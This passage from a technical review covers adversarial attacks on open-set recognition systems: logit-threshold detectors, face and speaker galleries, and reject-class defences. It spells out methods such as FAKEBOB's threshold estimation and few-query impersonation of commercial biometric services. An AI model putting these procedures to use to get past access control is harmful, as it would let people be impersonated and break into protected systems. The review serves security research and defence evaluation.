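| False familiarity, on unknown images | Many | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| False novelty, on known images | One | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| False novelty, on known images | Many | 0.07 | 0.06 |

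An AUROC of 0.01 means that an ordinary known image outscores an attacked unknown one in only 1% of pairs. For false familiarity, the one-step and iterated attacks had the same budget, so the fall from 0.12 to 0.01 reflects the better search. For false novelty, the budget also rose, from 0.04 to 0.07, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the better search from that of the larger budget. Enevoldsen and colleagues say the iterated attacks used the same budget or a smaller one, but the budget they list for the iterated false novelty attack is larger.

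They also don't state the scale of the pixel values. If values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.07 allows a change of about 18 levels out of 255, which can be visible. If they first divided the values by the standard deviation, as is common, 0.07 would allow a smaller change. The budgets are therefore hard to compare with those in other papers.

Raising the score was easier than lowering it, as Dietterich and Guyer had expected. False familiarity attacks could push the median score of unknown images above the 99th percentile of the original test scores, but false novelty attacks could not push the median score of known images below the 1st percentile. False novelty attacks still ruined the ranking of known images above unknown ones, because a known image only has to score lower than the unknown images to be misranked.

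### Breaking a ranking and breaking a threshold

The uninformed attacks seemed to reverse the order of difficulty. False novelty attacks on every image severely disrupted the ranking, because known images lost more of their score than unknown ones. False familiarity attacks on every image raised the scores enormously but left the AUROC mostly intact. Enevoldsen and colleagues conclude that raising a logit is an effective attack only when the attacker is informed.

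That conclusion holds for AUROC but not for a system with a fixed threshold. Suppose two known images score 9 and 8, two unknown images score 5 and 4, and the threshold is 6. The system makes no mistakes, and the AUROC is 1. If an uninformed attacker adds 10 to every score, the known images score 19 and 18 and the unknown ones 15 and 14. Every known image still outscores every unknown one, so the AUROC is still 1, but the system accepts all four images.

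An informed attacker would add 10 only to the unknown images. The known images would then score 9 and 8 and the unknown ones 15 and 14, so the AUROC would be 0. The operator is no worse off than before, since the system accepts the same two unknown images in both cases. The AUROC differs only because the attacker no longer raises the scores of the known images, which the system would have accepted anyway.

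Raising the threshold to 16 would stop the uninformed attack in this example, but it would also reject every unattacked known image. It would not help against an informed attacker, whose unknown images score higher than the known ones.

A very low AUROC, on the other hand, does guarantee that thresholds fail. Let $a$ be the share of known images that a threshold accepts and $r$ the share of unknown images that it rejects. An accepted known image always outscores a rejected unknown one, so

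$$\mathrm{AUROC}\ge a\,r$$

After the iterated false familiarity attack, the AUROC was 0.01, so any threshold that accepted 95% of the known images could reject only about 1% of the attacked unknown ones. After the iterated false novelty attack, the AUROC was 0.06, so a threshold that rejected half of the unknown images could accept at most 12% of the attacked known ones. A high AUROC does not guarantee that a particular threshold works, so a defence that keeps the AUROC high under attack may still leave an operator's threshold useless.

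Researchers often add a second measure, FPR95, the share of unknown inputs that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of known ones. It can show damage that AUROC misses. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a stronger PGD attack on its CIFAR-10 system doubled FPR95, while AUROC fell by 6.72%. But FPR95 can also miss damage if the tester recalculates the threshold from attacked known images. In the example above, the threshold would rise along with the scores and FPR95 would stay at 0. A test of a deployed system has to set the threshold on clean images and keep it unchanged during the attack.

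### Using the reaction to an attack as a score

Enevoldsen and colleagues also tried to turn the attack into a defence. An earlier out-of-distribution method, ODIN, perturbs each input to raise its confidence, on the assumption that known inputs respond more strongly. They defined an adversarial reaction score as the change in the maximum logit when the defender perturbs the image:

$$S_{\mathrm{adv}}(x)=\max_y f_y(x^{\mathrm{adv}})-\max_y f_y(x)$$

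In tests of every combination of objective, attack type and budget, the best was a one-step false novelty attack with $L_2$ and a budget of 0.051, which had an AUROC of 0.81. The plain maximum logit did better, at 0.83. Since 0.81 was the best of many attempts, it probably overstates the method's performance slightly.

The reaction score worked as well as it did because it largely duplicated the maximum logit. Among images with the same maximum logit, known and unknown ones reacted by about the same amount, so the reaction added almost no information. Dietterich and Guyer had also failed to find the difference in reaction that ODIN relies on.

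A related method has since had more success. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRO, which perturbs each input over several steps to reduce its confidence. PRO uses the lowest value it finds as the new score, whereas the reaction score uses only the size of the change. With the maximum softmax probability on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, PRO lowered the average FPR95 from 37.2% to 31.4%, but the AUROC rose only from 0.898 to 0.901. The gains were larger for some scores on a network trained for robustness. These tests measured how well PRO detected unfamiliar images, with the defender making the perturbations, so they don't establish that it would resist an attacker who designed an image to fool it.

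### How general is the weakness?

Enevoldsen and colleagues tested one dataset, one architecture and one score. They acknowledge that other networks and the maximum softmax probability might behave differently. Their exact AUROCs may well differ in other settings, but evidence from related tasks makes it unlikely that the weakness is limited to VGG32.

*RODEO* (2025) reports attacks on novelty detectors, which treat all their training data as a single normal class. Under a 1,000-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, the detector CSI had an AUROC of at most 0.041 on each of eleven datasets, while DeepSVDD's AUROC ranged from 0 to 0.487. *HALO* (2025) describes attacks on detectors that use softmax outputs. The attacker moves the probabilities towards an even split to make an input look unfamiliar, or away from one to make it look familiar. The same attack substantially lowered the AUROC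 of a detector that uses a Mahalanobis distance, even though it did not target that distance.

Researchers seldom run such tests on newer open-set methods. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) combined five ways of training a network with five ways of scoring its outputs, including the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit and OpenMax. They tested the combinations on CIFAR and ImageNet, but their study design has no adversarial attack. It does include operational open-set accuracy, which measures performance at one working threshold. This measure would detect the failure that AUROC misses if it were applied to perturbed images with the threshold already fixed.

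COSTARR tries to correct the weakness that the familiarity hypothesis describes. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that many features barely affect a class's logit because their weights are close to zero, and that unknown images often activate those features in unusual ways. Their score multiplies the maximum logit, rescaled to between 0 and 1, by the similarity between the image's features and the average features for the predicted class. For the ImageNet class in their example, known images averaged 0.647 and confidently classified unknown images averaged 0.369, a much wider gap than between the logits. An attacker would have to both raise the logit and match the average features. LOTS met a similar requirement when it defeated OpenMax, but the experiments that Rabinowitz and colleagues describe use unperturbed images, so COSTARR's resistance to attack is an open question.

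The standard benchmarks give researchers little reason to run attacks. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) points out that suites such as OpenOOD focus on natural changes in the data and on image corruptions. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) says many detectors can still mistake perturbed unfamiliar inputs for normal ones.

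Some recent papers report a different kind of adversarial test. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) tests the rejection of uncertain predictions under FGSM and PGD attacks. PGD made the classifier overconfident that AI-generated images were natural, and a confidence threshold is least useful against such confident errors. However, both classes were known, so the attack did not disguise an unknown class as a known one.

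*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from an existing classifier: the overall level of its logits, how easily its decision could change, and whether its output stays the same when the image is flipped or cropped. Gursoy and Mansard tested ten attacks on four ImageNet networks. TriScore had a better average AUROC than 15 other detectors on all four networks, and several strong detectors were close to chance on at least one. Gursoy and Mansard state that the attacks were not adaptive. The attacks altered images of known classes to change the classifier's response, and a detector succeeded if it flagged the altered images. A false familiarity attack would instead start with an image of an unknown class and would need to keep all three signals normal.

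## Can systems that match against enrolled examples be attacked, even without access to the model?

OpenMax and the logit thresholds work with a list of classes fixed during training. That doesn't suit an office door that opens for employees, because people join and leave, and retraining the network each time would be impractical. Such a door needs open-set identification, in which the system stores examples of each enrolled person, compares every new input with them, and rejects the input if nothing matches well enough.

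To build one, an engineer takes a trained network, removes its last layer and uses the features underneath as a description of the input. This list of numbers is the feature vector. Two photographs of one person should give similar vectors, even if the network never saw that person in training. The stored vectors form the gallery, and each person's entry, often an average over several photographs, is a template. Many systems compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

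$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. With $S_i(x)$ for the similarity between input $x$ and the template of person $i$, and $\theta$ for the acceptance threshold, the decision is

$$D(x)=\begin{cases}\arg\max_i S_i(x) & \text{if } \max_i S_i(x)\ge\theta\\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

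Enrolment takes the place of training in these systems, so an enrolled person counts as a known class and a stranger as an unknown one. A system with only one enrolled person does verification, as when a phone checks its owner's face.

Police face searches show why rejection matters. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) links false arrests to searches in which the top-ranked match was wrong because the person pictured was not in the gallery. *VoxBlink2* (2024) sets up the same task for voices, with access control as the application. Radio receivers can also recognise registered devices and reject rogue ones, because tiny manufacturing flaws in a transmitter mark its signal, as Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues describe in *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting For Wireless Security* (2025). Image retrieval also compares feature vectors, but it usually returns a ranked list without rejecting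 anything.

### Moving a feature vector instead of a class score

Suppose Ann's template is (1, 0), Ben's is (0, 1) and the threshold is 0.8. A stranger with the vector (0.71, 0.71) has a similarity of 0.71 to both, so the system rejects the stranger. A false familiarity attack only has to turn the vector to (0.8, 0.6) for the system to accept the stranger as Ann. A false novelty attack on Ann has to turn her vector away from (1, 0) without bringing it so close to (0, 1) that the system accepts her as Ben. Turning it to (−1, 0) would work, because that vector matches neither template.

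Attacks such as FGSM change a class score, which moves the feature vector only as a side effect. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, argue that this works poorly on people or objects absent from training, because the score's gradient points along the weights of some training class that may have little to do with them. Their opposite-direction feature attack uses the vector itself. With $f_X$ for the original image's vector and $f_{X'}$ for the perturbed image's, it minimises

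$$J(X')=\left\|\frac{f_{X'}}{\|f_{X'}\|}+\frac{f_X}{\|f_X\|}\right\|^2=2+2\cos(f_{X'},f_X)$$

The loss reaches 0 when the new vector points exactly opposite the old one. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to the old vector then has a similarity of −0.9 to the new one. The attacker needs the model's parameters but not the gallery.

Anyone who reprograms the attack should start from a slightly altered image, because the cosine is at its maximum at the original image and its exact gradient there is zero. Zheng and colleagues' gradient formula is nonzero there only because it treats the vector's length as fixed.

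They tested the attack on two retrieval datasets, each split so that no test class appeared in training. Market-1501 has photographs of pedestrians from six campus cameras, and CUB-200-2011 has photographs of 200 bird species. The table gives Recall@1, the percentage of queries whose top result showed the right person or species, and compares the attack with the most damaging of three attacks on class scores. Budgets are in pixel levels out of 255.

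| Budget | Market-1501, feature attack | Market-1501, best class-score attack | CUB-200-2011, feature attack | CUB-200-2011, best class-score attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.56 | 88.56 | 44.53 | 44.53 |
| 2 | 82.54 | 81.06 | 39.26 | 37.61 |
| 4 | 53.59 | 61.19 | 26.18 | 26.49 |
| 8 | 11.02 | 28.12 | 7.95 | 13.50 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 4.87 | 1.81 | 8.74 |

The feature attack has no advantage at the smallest budget but a large one at budgets of 8 and above. It did less damage to a stronger pedestrian model, whose Recall@1 fell from 92.70% to 34.00% at a budget of 16, only slightly lower than the 37.11% under FGSM. Perturbations computed on one network transferred to another with a different design, cutting its Recall@1 from 89.96% to 10.24%.

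Despite the paper's title, these systems had no rejection threshold. Low recall shows that the correct matches dropped in the ranking, but the wrong image at the top might still have passed a threshold, in which case the system would have made a false identification instead of rejecting the input. A real gallery can also hold several photographs of the same person, any of which could match. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), a study of perturbations meant to hide people from face recognition, therefore includes a test in which an evasion succeeds only if none of the person's other photographs match.

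### Impersonating an enrolled face

LOTS, the attack that defeated OpenMax, began as an attack on face matching. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, used the same squared-distance loss but applied it to a deeper layer, with the victim's template as the target. (*FAME* (2026) describes a version that aims at a single enrolled photograph.)

The gallery held templates for all 2,622 people in the VGG Face dataset. The attacks used photographs of 12 celebrities, six of whom were in the dataset and six of whom were not. With full access to the network, the attacks altered each photograph to pass as every other person in the gallery. Every attempt succeeded against the systems that compared feature vectors, and about 98.3% succeeded against the network's ordinary class outputs. Cosine matching recognised people more accurately than Euclidean distance, but was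 also the easiest system to fool. For the six people outside the dataset, the average perceptual similarity between the original and altered photographs was between 0.989 and 0.996.

With the six outsiders, the attack turned real photographs of unknown classes into known ones, which the OpenMax experiment did not do. However, Rozsa and colleagues used a threshold that was lenient for a gallery, since one in 1,000 comparisons between different people would match by accident. If the comparisons were independent, a stranger compared with 2,622 templates would have a 93% chance of matching somebody without any attack. The attack could still make a stranger match a particular person, but the experiment does not show how visible the changes would be at a threshold strict enough for a search. Rozsa and colleagues expected LOTS to work at stricter thresholds and were unsure only about visibility.

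### Finding the threshold from outside

A burglar doesn't usually have the network's parameters. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, attacked speaker recognition with nothing but the system's replies, which contained the decision and a similarity score for each enrolled speaker. To make a stranger's recording $x$ pass as speaker $t$, their attack, FAKEBOB, minimises

$$f(x)=\max\Big\{\max\big(\theta,\ \max_{i\ne t}S_i(x)\big)-S_t(x),\ -\kappa\Big\}$$

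The inner maximum is the score that $t$'s score must exceed, which is the higher of the threshold and the best rival's score. With $\kappa=0$, the attack stops once $t$'s score reaches this value. With a larger $\kappa$, it continues until $t$'s score is above it by a safety margin.

FAKEBOB estimates the gradient by sending 50 copies of the recording, each with a little random noise $u_j$ of scale $\sigma$, and averaging the noise in proportion to the resulting loss:

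$$\nabla f(x)\approx\frac{1}{50\,\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{50}f(x+\sigma u_j)\,u_j$$

It then takes a small step according to the sign of the estimate, as PGD does, and keeps every sample of the sound wave within the budget.

The loss contains the threshold $\theta$, which the attacker doesn't know. Chen and colleagues estimate it by starting with a recording that the system rejects. Suppose the recording's best score is 1.00 and the true threshold is 1.45. The algorithm sets a provisional target one tenth higher, at 1.10, and perturbs the recording until its score gets there. If the system still rejects it, the target rises to 1.20, then 1.30, and so on. When the recording reaches 1.47 on the way to 1.50, the system accepts it and the algorithm returns 1.47 as its estimate. A slight overestimate is harmless because the attack only aims a little too high, but an underestimate could make the attack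 stop too early.

The algorithm estimated a true threshold of 1.45 as 1.47. Across five thresholds on each of two systems, its estimates were at most 0.03 too high, and the slowest took 13.4 minutes.

### Success on open-set identification

Chen and colleagues enrolled five speakers and used four others as impostors. On two open-source identification systems, 99% of attempts to pass as a chosen speaker succeeded, after an average of 4,300 queries on one and 1,900 on the other. On a third system, based on a deep network, every attempt succeeded. The attack on that system needed about 4,750 queries to pass as a chosen speaker but only 1,300 to pass as any enrolled speaker. The perturbation had less than 0.1% of the speech's power.

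The thresholds were loose, accepting roughly one in ten unaltered impostor recordings. But when Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the first two systems with stricter thresholds, the success rate stayed at 99%, while the number of queries rose by about 40%. The gallery was also very small, with five speakers. In a larger one, an attacker would have more people to be mistaken for, but would have to outscore more of the other enrolled speakers to impersonate a particular person.

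The results on commercial systems are weaker than the headline figure of 99% suggests. FAKEBOB succeeded every time against Talentedsoft, a Chinese service, within 2,500 queries on average, but this was verification with one enrolled speaker. Microsoft Azure offered open-set identification but returned only a coarse confidence level with each decision, so Chen and colleagues computed the perturbations on their own system and tested whether they transferred. Azure accepted none of the test impostors' unaltered recordings. Of 100 altered recordings, it accepted 26 as the intended speaker and 41 as somebody enrolled. Doubling the perturbation limit raised these figures to 34 and 57, but made the noise more than half as powerful as the speech.

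They also tried four defences, borrowed from speech recognition, on one of the open-source identification systems:

- A median filter, which smooths the sound wave, stopped nearly all recordings made with $\kappa=0$, but at the cost of rejecting at least 35% of genuine speakers, up from 4.2%. It did not stop recordings made with a safety margin. When FAKEBOB attacked the filtered system directly, 90% of attempts succeeded within 250 steps.
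- Downsampling the audio and restoring it also failed against recordings with a safety margin. At a stronger setting it made the direct attack easier, perhaps because it damaged the recogniser itself.
- Rounding the sound wave to coarse levels left the system unable to find speech in any recording, genuine or altered.
- A detector that looks for inconsistencies in the transcribed words had an AUROC of about 0.5. FAKEBOB changes who seems to be speaking and leaves the words alone, so the detector had nothing to find.

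The direct attacks on the first two are adaptive tests in a basic sense, since the attacker's queries pass through the defence.

### Fewer queries in 2026

Defenders can easily notice and limit thousands of queries. Newer attacks need far fewer because they search among plausible voices or faces instead of adjusting raw audio samples or pixels. These attacks target the same acceptance rule, but the attacker's task is easier because they generate new speech or a new face with no perturbation budget.

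In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that turns a speaker's feature vector back into speech. Their attack used the verification system's scores as a guide and needed no recording of the victim. It succeeded every time on five systems, with an average of about 300 queries at the ordinary threshold and 800 at a stricter one. A one-shot version with 50 queries succeeded in 62% to 92% of cases at the ordinary threshold and 17% to 60% at the stricter one. They did not test commercial services because the providers refused permission.

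The attack on face recognition in *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) needed 100 scores. It works because different face networks arrange people in similar ways. If $x_i$ is the vector of the attacker's $i$-th photograph in the attacker's own network, and $y$ is the victim's unknown vector, the $i$-th score is roughly $x_i\cdot y$. The attacker estimates $y$ from the resulting 100 equations and generates a matching face. The generated faces did not look much like the victims, but 99.9% of them passed Amazon Rekognition at its default threshold of 80, and 92.8% passed at 99, the level Amazon recommends for law enforcement.

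Both attacks targeted verification. They still matter for open-set identification, because a gallery system that uses the same scores and threshold will accept any input that reaches the threshold for one enrolled person, though it might identify the input as someone else enrolled. However, gallery systems often need stricter thresholds, and there are still few direct tests. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) notes that open-set face identification has received little dedicated attention even without an attacker. The results are a poor guide for radio transmitters, since the attacker's own hardware and the path to the receiver would both alter the perturbed signal.

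### What a secret threshold protects

Keeping the threshold secret does little to protect a system that reveals its scores. The threshold must lie above every rejected score and no higher than any accepted one, so an attacker can narrow the range with each reply. Kim and colleagues' attack doesn't need an estimate of the threshold, because it produces the closest match it can.

Hiding the scores helps more. Against Azure, it forced Chen and colleagues to rely on transfer attacks, which succeeded much less often. Some attacks use only the system's decisions, but *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that a successful query-based attack usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries, so a strict limit on attempts could prevent it. Hwang and colleagues point out that scores can still leak, because a service may send them to the user's device even if the screen shows only "accept" or "reject".

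An attacker may also be able to buy the same recogniser. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, assume a target that returns only its decisions and allows at most 30 attempts. They pay for the commercial service behind it, use its scores to learn where faces cluster, and generate a few faces that each match unusually many people. This raised the chance of impersonation by up to 9.5 times over trying ordinary photographs. The risk to one person is still small. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, thirty attempts with ordinary photographs succeed about 0.03% of the time, and a 9.5-fold increase keeps the chance below 0.3%. A gallery is more exposed, because the attacker needs to match only one of the people in it.

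Changing the recogniser may protect a system more than hiding its settings. When Kim and colleagues attacked a network designed to arrange faces differently from publicly available networks, they succeeded 0.13% of the time, compared with 85% to 89% on two ordinary networks of the same architecture. But they kept the attacker's own network fixed, so an attacker who obtained or imitated the unusual network might regain much of the lost success rate.

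## Does adding a reject class stop adversarial examples?

The systems described so far apply a rule, such as a threshold, to a trained network's output. A reject class instead builds rejection into the network as an extra output with its own logit. The network is trained to choose this class for anything other than a clean image of a known class. Papers also call it a null, background or none-of-the-above class.

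Most researchers who have tried adding a reject class as a defence wanted to stop ordinary adversarial examples, such as a perturbed image of a cat that the network labels "dog". They took the extra class from open-set recognition, but they count the defence as successful if the network either recognises the cat or rejects the image. They therefore also count it as a success when a false novelty attack makes the network reject an image from a known class.

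### Closing off the empty space

A closed-set classifier divides the whole input space among the known classes, although real images occupy only a tiny part of it. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, argue that this makes the classifier vulnerable, because training never constrains its outputs in the unused space. A reject class could cover that space and leave each known class with a small region around its genuine examples. An attacker would then have to cross the reject region to get from one known class to another.

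Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, demonstrates the effect of a reject class with three-pixel images. Each image contains a ramp in two adjacent pixels, and the third pixel is black. A "down" ramp has brightness values of 2/3 and 1/3, an "up" ramp has the reverse, and each pixel gets up to 0.05 of random noise. Every possible image is a point in a cube, and genuine ramps fill about 0.2% of it. A small network trained only on ramps divided the entire cube between "down" and "up". When Roos replaced half of the training images with random noise labelled as the reject class, the regions for the two ramps shrank to fit closely around the genuine examples.

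In this cube, a perfect down ramp is (2/3, 1/3, 0) and the matching up ramp is (1/3, 2/3, 0). If a closed-set classifier puts its border halfway between them, an attacker has to change two pixels by 1/6 each, or about 0.17, to turn one label into the other. Now suppose each class keeps only a box extending a distance $w$ from the perfect example, and the network rejects everything else. Causing a wrong label then takes a change of $1/3-w$, while causing a rejection takes anything over $w$. These two distances always add up to 1/3, and with $w=0.05$ they are about 0.28 and 0.05. The reject class therefore makes a wrong label harder to cause but a false novelty attack easier.

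Random noise can fill the cube of possible three-pixel images, but not the far larger space of images of realistic size. Roos calculates that there are more than $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images of even 28 by 28 pixels. The training examples for the reject class can cover only a tiny fraction of these, so the choice of examples determines which parts of the space the network learns to reject.

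### What to put in the reject class

Hosseini and colleagues fill the reject class with perturbed copies of known images, a method they call NULL labelling. They first train the network briefly on clean images, then run an attack that alters one pixel at a time and record how many pixels it must alter in each image to change the network's label. For example, if altering 5% of the pixels changes the label of half the images, an image altered that much gets a training target of 50% "NULL". For handwritten digits, the rest of the target would be 45% for the correct digit and 5% shared among the other nine. They grade the targets because ordinary test images also differ a little from the training images, and a network trained to reject every small difference would reject many of them.

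The extra class barely changed accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the network scored 99.46%, compared with 99.35% for an ordinary network of the same design. On German traffic signs, it scored 97.37%, compared with 97.77%.

The attackers in these tests had no access to the network's parameters. They trained a substitute network on as few as 100 labelled digits or 150 traffic signs, computed perturbations on it and used them against the target. Against an ordinary digit network, an attack aimed at a chosen wrong digit succeeded 66% of the time with a tenth of the maximum perturbation. Against NULL labelling, no attack on digits succeeded, counting a rejection as a failed attack. On traffic signs, the success rate was close to zero when the attacker altered a limited number of pixels, and below 10% when all of them could be altered slightly. Moderate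 perturbations caused most of the remaining errors, since the network usually recognised lightly perturbed signs and rejected heavily perturbed ones.

Hosseini and colleagues also let the attacker query the system and include "NULL" in the substitute model. This barely helped the attacker, who learned little about the borders between the known classes because the system returned "NULL" for most queries. The result is decent evidence that a reject class helps protect a remote service that returns only labels, but it does not cover an attacker who has the model's parameters.

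McCoyd and Wagner's 2018 background class defence fills the extra class with images from outside the known classes. These are closer than perturbed copies of known images to what an open-set system has to reject. But they may do little to stop an attack that moves an image from one known class to another, because images that look like neither a cat nor a dog can lie far from every perturbed cat.

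Roos used three kinds of artificial image for the digit experiments: random noise, the average of two different digits, and digits cut into tiles and shuffled. Roos tested all seven combinations of these, with 30 networks for each. Roos computed the perturbations with FGSM on an ordinary network, using the smallest budget that changed the network's label for each digit. This budget was most often near 0.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Roos then showed the perturbed digits to the networks with a reject class.

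Training on noise alone gave little protection. Training on averaged digits prevented nearly all wrong labels up to a perturbation budget of about 0.6, and training on shuffled digits did so from about 0.5 upwards, so networks trained on both resisted attacks across the whole range. Their accuracy on clean digits stayed at about 99%. However, they avoided wrong labels almost entirely by rejecting inputs. Above a budget of 0.1, the best networks rejected nearly every perturbed digit, including many that a person could read easily.

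Roos's explanation for why training on averaged digits works suggests that the method may not carry over to photographs. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, and both FGSM and averaging two digits produce grey ones. A network trained to reject averaged digits may therefore reject perturbed digits largely because they contain grey. Photographs already contain many intermediate values, so the presence of such values would not distinguish a perturbed photograph from a clean one. Roos proposes testing photographs and stronger attacks such as PGD next.

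### Why standard attacks stop at the reject class

Roos computed the perturbations on a network that had not been trained to reject inputs, so nothing in the calculation steered them away from the reject class. Full access to the defended network does not solve this problem by itself, because many standard attacks count any change of label as a success, including a change to "unknown".

Suppose a network has logits for "cat", "dog" and "unknown", and the attacker starts with a photograph of a cat.

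| Image | Cat | Dog | Unknown | Answer | Loss for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 1 | 3 | Cat | 0.05 |
| After an untargeted attack | 3 | 2 | 5 | Unknown | 2.17 |
| After an attack aimed at "dog" | 3 | 5 | 2 | Dog | 2.17 |

An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label, which it can do by raising any other logit. The gradient weights each of these other logits by its softmax probability. For the clean image, the probabilities are 4.7% for "unknown" and 0.6% for "dog", so the first step weights "unknown" more than seven times as heavily as "dog". By the second row, the ratio is about twenty to one. Extra steps will tend to push the image further into the reject class.

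The loss depends only on the probability of "cat", so it is the same in the last two rows and can't be used to detect the mistake. In an attack targeting "dog", by contrast, the gradient at the second row raises "dog" and lowers "unknown", which is now the main obstacle to that target.

Other kinds of attack can fail for similar reasons. DeepFool moves an image towards the nearest border of its correct class, which will take it towards the reject class if that class surrounds every known one. The boundary attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original photograph, keeping the label wrong. If "unknown" counts as wrong, the attack can finish just outside the "cat" region, where the network rejects the image.

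The repair is to change what counts as success. With $y$ for the correct class and $r$ for the reject class, an attacker can maximise

$$M(x)=\max_{k\ne y,\,r} f_k(x)-\max\big(f_y(x),\,f_r(x)\big)$$

which is positive only when a wrong known class beats both the correct class and the reject class. In the three rows of the table, $M$ is −5, −3 and 2, so it separates the rejected image from the mislabelled one. Alternatively, the attacker can run a targeted attack on each wrong class in turn and keep any that works. With ten known classes, that means nine attacks on each image and no increase in the perturbation budget.

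FAKEBOB's loss for speaker recognition had much the same form, with the acceptance threshold in place of the reject logit $f_r$. That threshold is fixed, but the network computes $f_r$ from the pixels, so the attacker can lower $f_r$ as well as raise the score that must exceed it.

### The tests at the Naval Postgraduate School

Much of the later work on reject classes comes from the US Naval Postgraduate School. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Barton, Jatho and Berzins (2021) proposed treating the sparse space between known classes as a barrier class. Students there then tried different ways to train one, and the early results looked strong.

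*Exploring Neural Network Defenses with Adversarial Mixup* (Andrianopoulos, 2023) used mixtures of clean and perturbed images. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 91% to 95%, and several popular attacks stopped working. The tests included a wide range of attacks, some with up to 1,000 iterations. But using many kinds of attack and many iterations doesn't make the tests stronger if the attacks are set up to count "unknown" as a success.

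Kallis (2023), in *Detecting and Defending Against Different Families of Adversarial Example Attacks*, combined several attacks in the same training image so that the reject class might also cover attacks absent from training. Over ten attacks, the average success rate was 12% against the best network, 31% against a network trained on images with the most informative part of another image pasted in, and 77% against a comparison method. These averages can understate the risk, because an attacker can choose the most successful attack. The average would also be 12% if one attack always succeeded and the other nine succeeded about 2% of the time. Kallis also illustrates how a reject class can cover only small regions around the perturbed images used in training, leaving other parts of the border between known classes unprotected.

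Mendolia (2023), in *Reducing Adversarial Failures in Neural Networks*, noted that networks with a reject class did less well against some of the more complex attacks, and tried to correct this by biasing the predictions towards rejection. The bias reduced the success of some of these attacks on CIFAR-10. The simplest such bias adds a constant to the reject logit. Adding 2 would not stop the attack in the last row of the table, because the logit for "dog" would still be higher than the logit for "unknown", at 5 to 4. Adding 4 would stop it, but the network would also reject the clean cat, by 7 to 6.

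Jatho (2023), in *Finding and Fixing Fragility in Machine Learning*, combined a reject class with randomness in the network. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the success rate of AutoAttack was lower than the network's error rate on clean images. AutoAttack is a standard package that runs four attacks in turn and stops on an image once any of them has changed its label. Unless modified, it stops when the network rejects an image, without looking for a version that passes as another known class. A very low AutoAttack success rate is therefore hard to interpret for this kind of defence. The dissertation also introduces 16 adaptive attacks, built from eight existing ones, to overcome reject classes, randomness or both.

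In *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, Jatho, Barton and colleagues (2026) analysed how seven prominent attacks on image classifiers and one on text classifiers fail against a reject class, then used what they learned to adapt the attacks. Their experiments with the adapted attacks show that adding a reject class does not, on its own, solve the problem of adversarial examples. Text attacks commonly swap words or characters instead of making tiny changes to pixel values, so the weakness does not seem to be limited to images.

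As with OpenMax, people who had worked on the defence helped to break it. Jatho and Barton had proposed the barrier class in 2021, and their co-author McClure had supervised Mendolia's thesis. Other published defences have also failed under adaptive attack. The result casts doubt on the earlier success rates but doesn't show that they would all fall to zero. A particular network might still resist an adapted attack better than an ordinary one would, though the older tests can't establish this.

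### What protection remains

A reject class probably makes attacks harder for an attacker who has to rely on a substitute network. Hosseini and colleagues found that queries helped such an attacker little, even when the substitute included the reject class. They also found that attackers with more labelled data succeed more often, so it is less clear how long this protection would last.

The extra computation is a minor obstacle for an attacker who has the network's parameters. The perturbation budget matters more, and the three-pixel example suggests that a reject class could force the attacker to use a larger one (0.28 instead of 0.17). But that figure depends on the reject region completely separating the other classes, which is easy in three dimensions and may be impossible in 150,000. To measure the gain on real images, a researcher would have to find the smallest budget at which adapted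 attacks succeed, with and without the reject class. The researcher would also have to report how many clean images each network rejects, since a network can always make wrong labels harder to induce by rejecting more images.

A reject class can be combined with adversarial training, but both methods need the space between the known classes. Adversarial training teaches the network to keep the correct label throughout the perturbation budget, which widens the region for each known class. In the three-pixel example, a budget of 0.1 widens $w$ from 0.05 to 0.15. An attacker then needs a change of more than 0.15 to get a perfect ramp rejected, which is an improvement, but only 0.18 to get it mislabelled. At a budget of about 0.12 the regions meet, leaving no space between them for the reject class. The combination therefore makes most sense when the known classes are far apart relative to the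 budget.

The attack used in training also has to avoid the reject class. If it uses the ordinary loss, the network will classify many of the perturbed images as "unknown" and train on few that it assigns to a wrong known class. NULL labelling partly addresses this with a training attack that aims for equal probabilities on all the known classes and zero on "NULL". However, Hosseini and colleagues did not test it against an attacker with full access who also tried to avoid the "NULL" class.

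All of these defences start from perturbed images of known classes, and protecting those images does not ensure the network will reject a perturbed fox. Suppose the fox produces logits of 2 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 5 for "unknown". A false familiarity attack would have to raise "dog" by 2 to reach a fixed threshold of 5. With a reject class, the attack can succeed by raising "dog" by slightly more than 1 and lowering "unknown" by the same amount.

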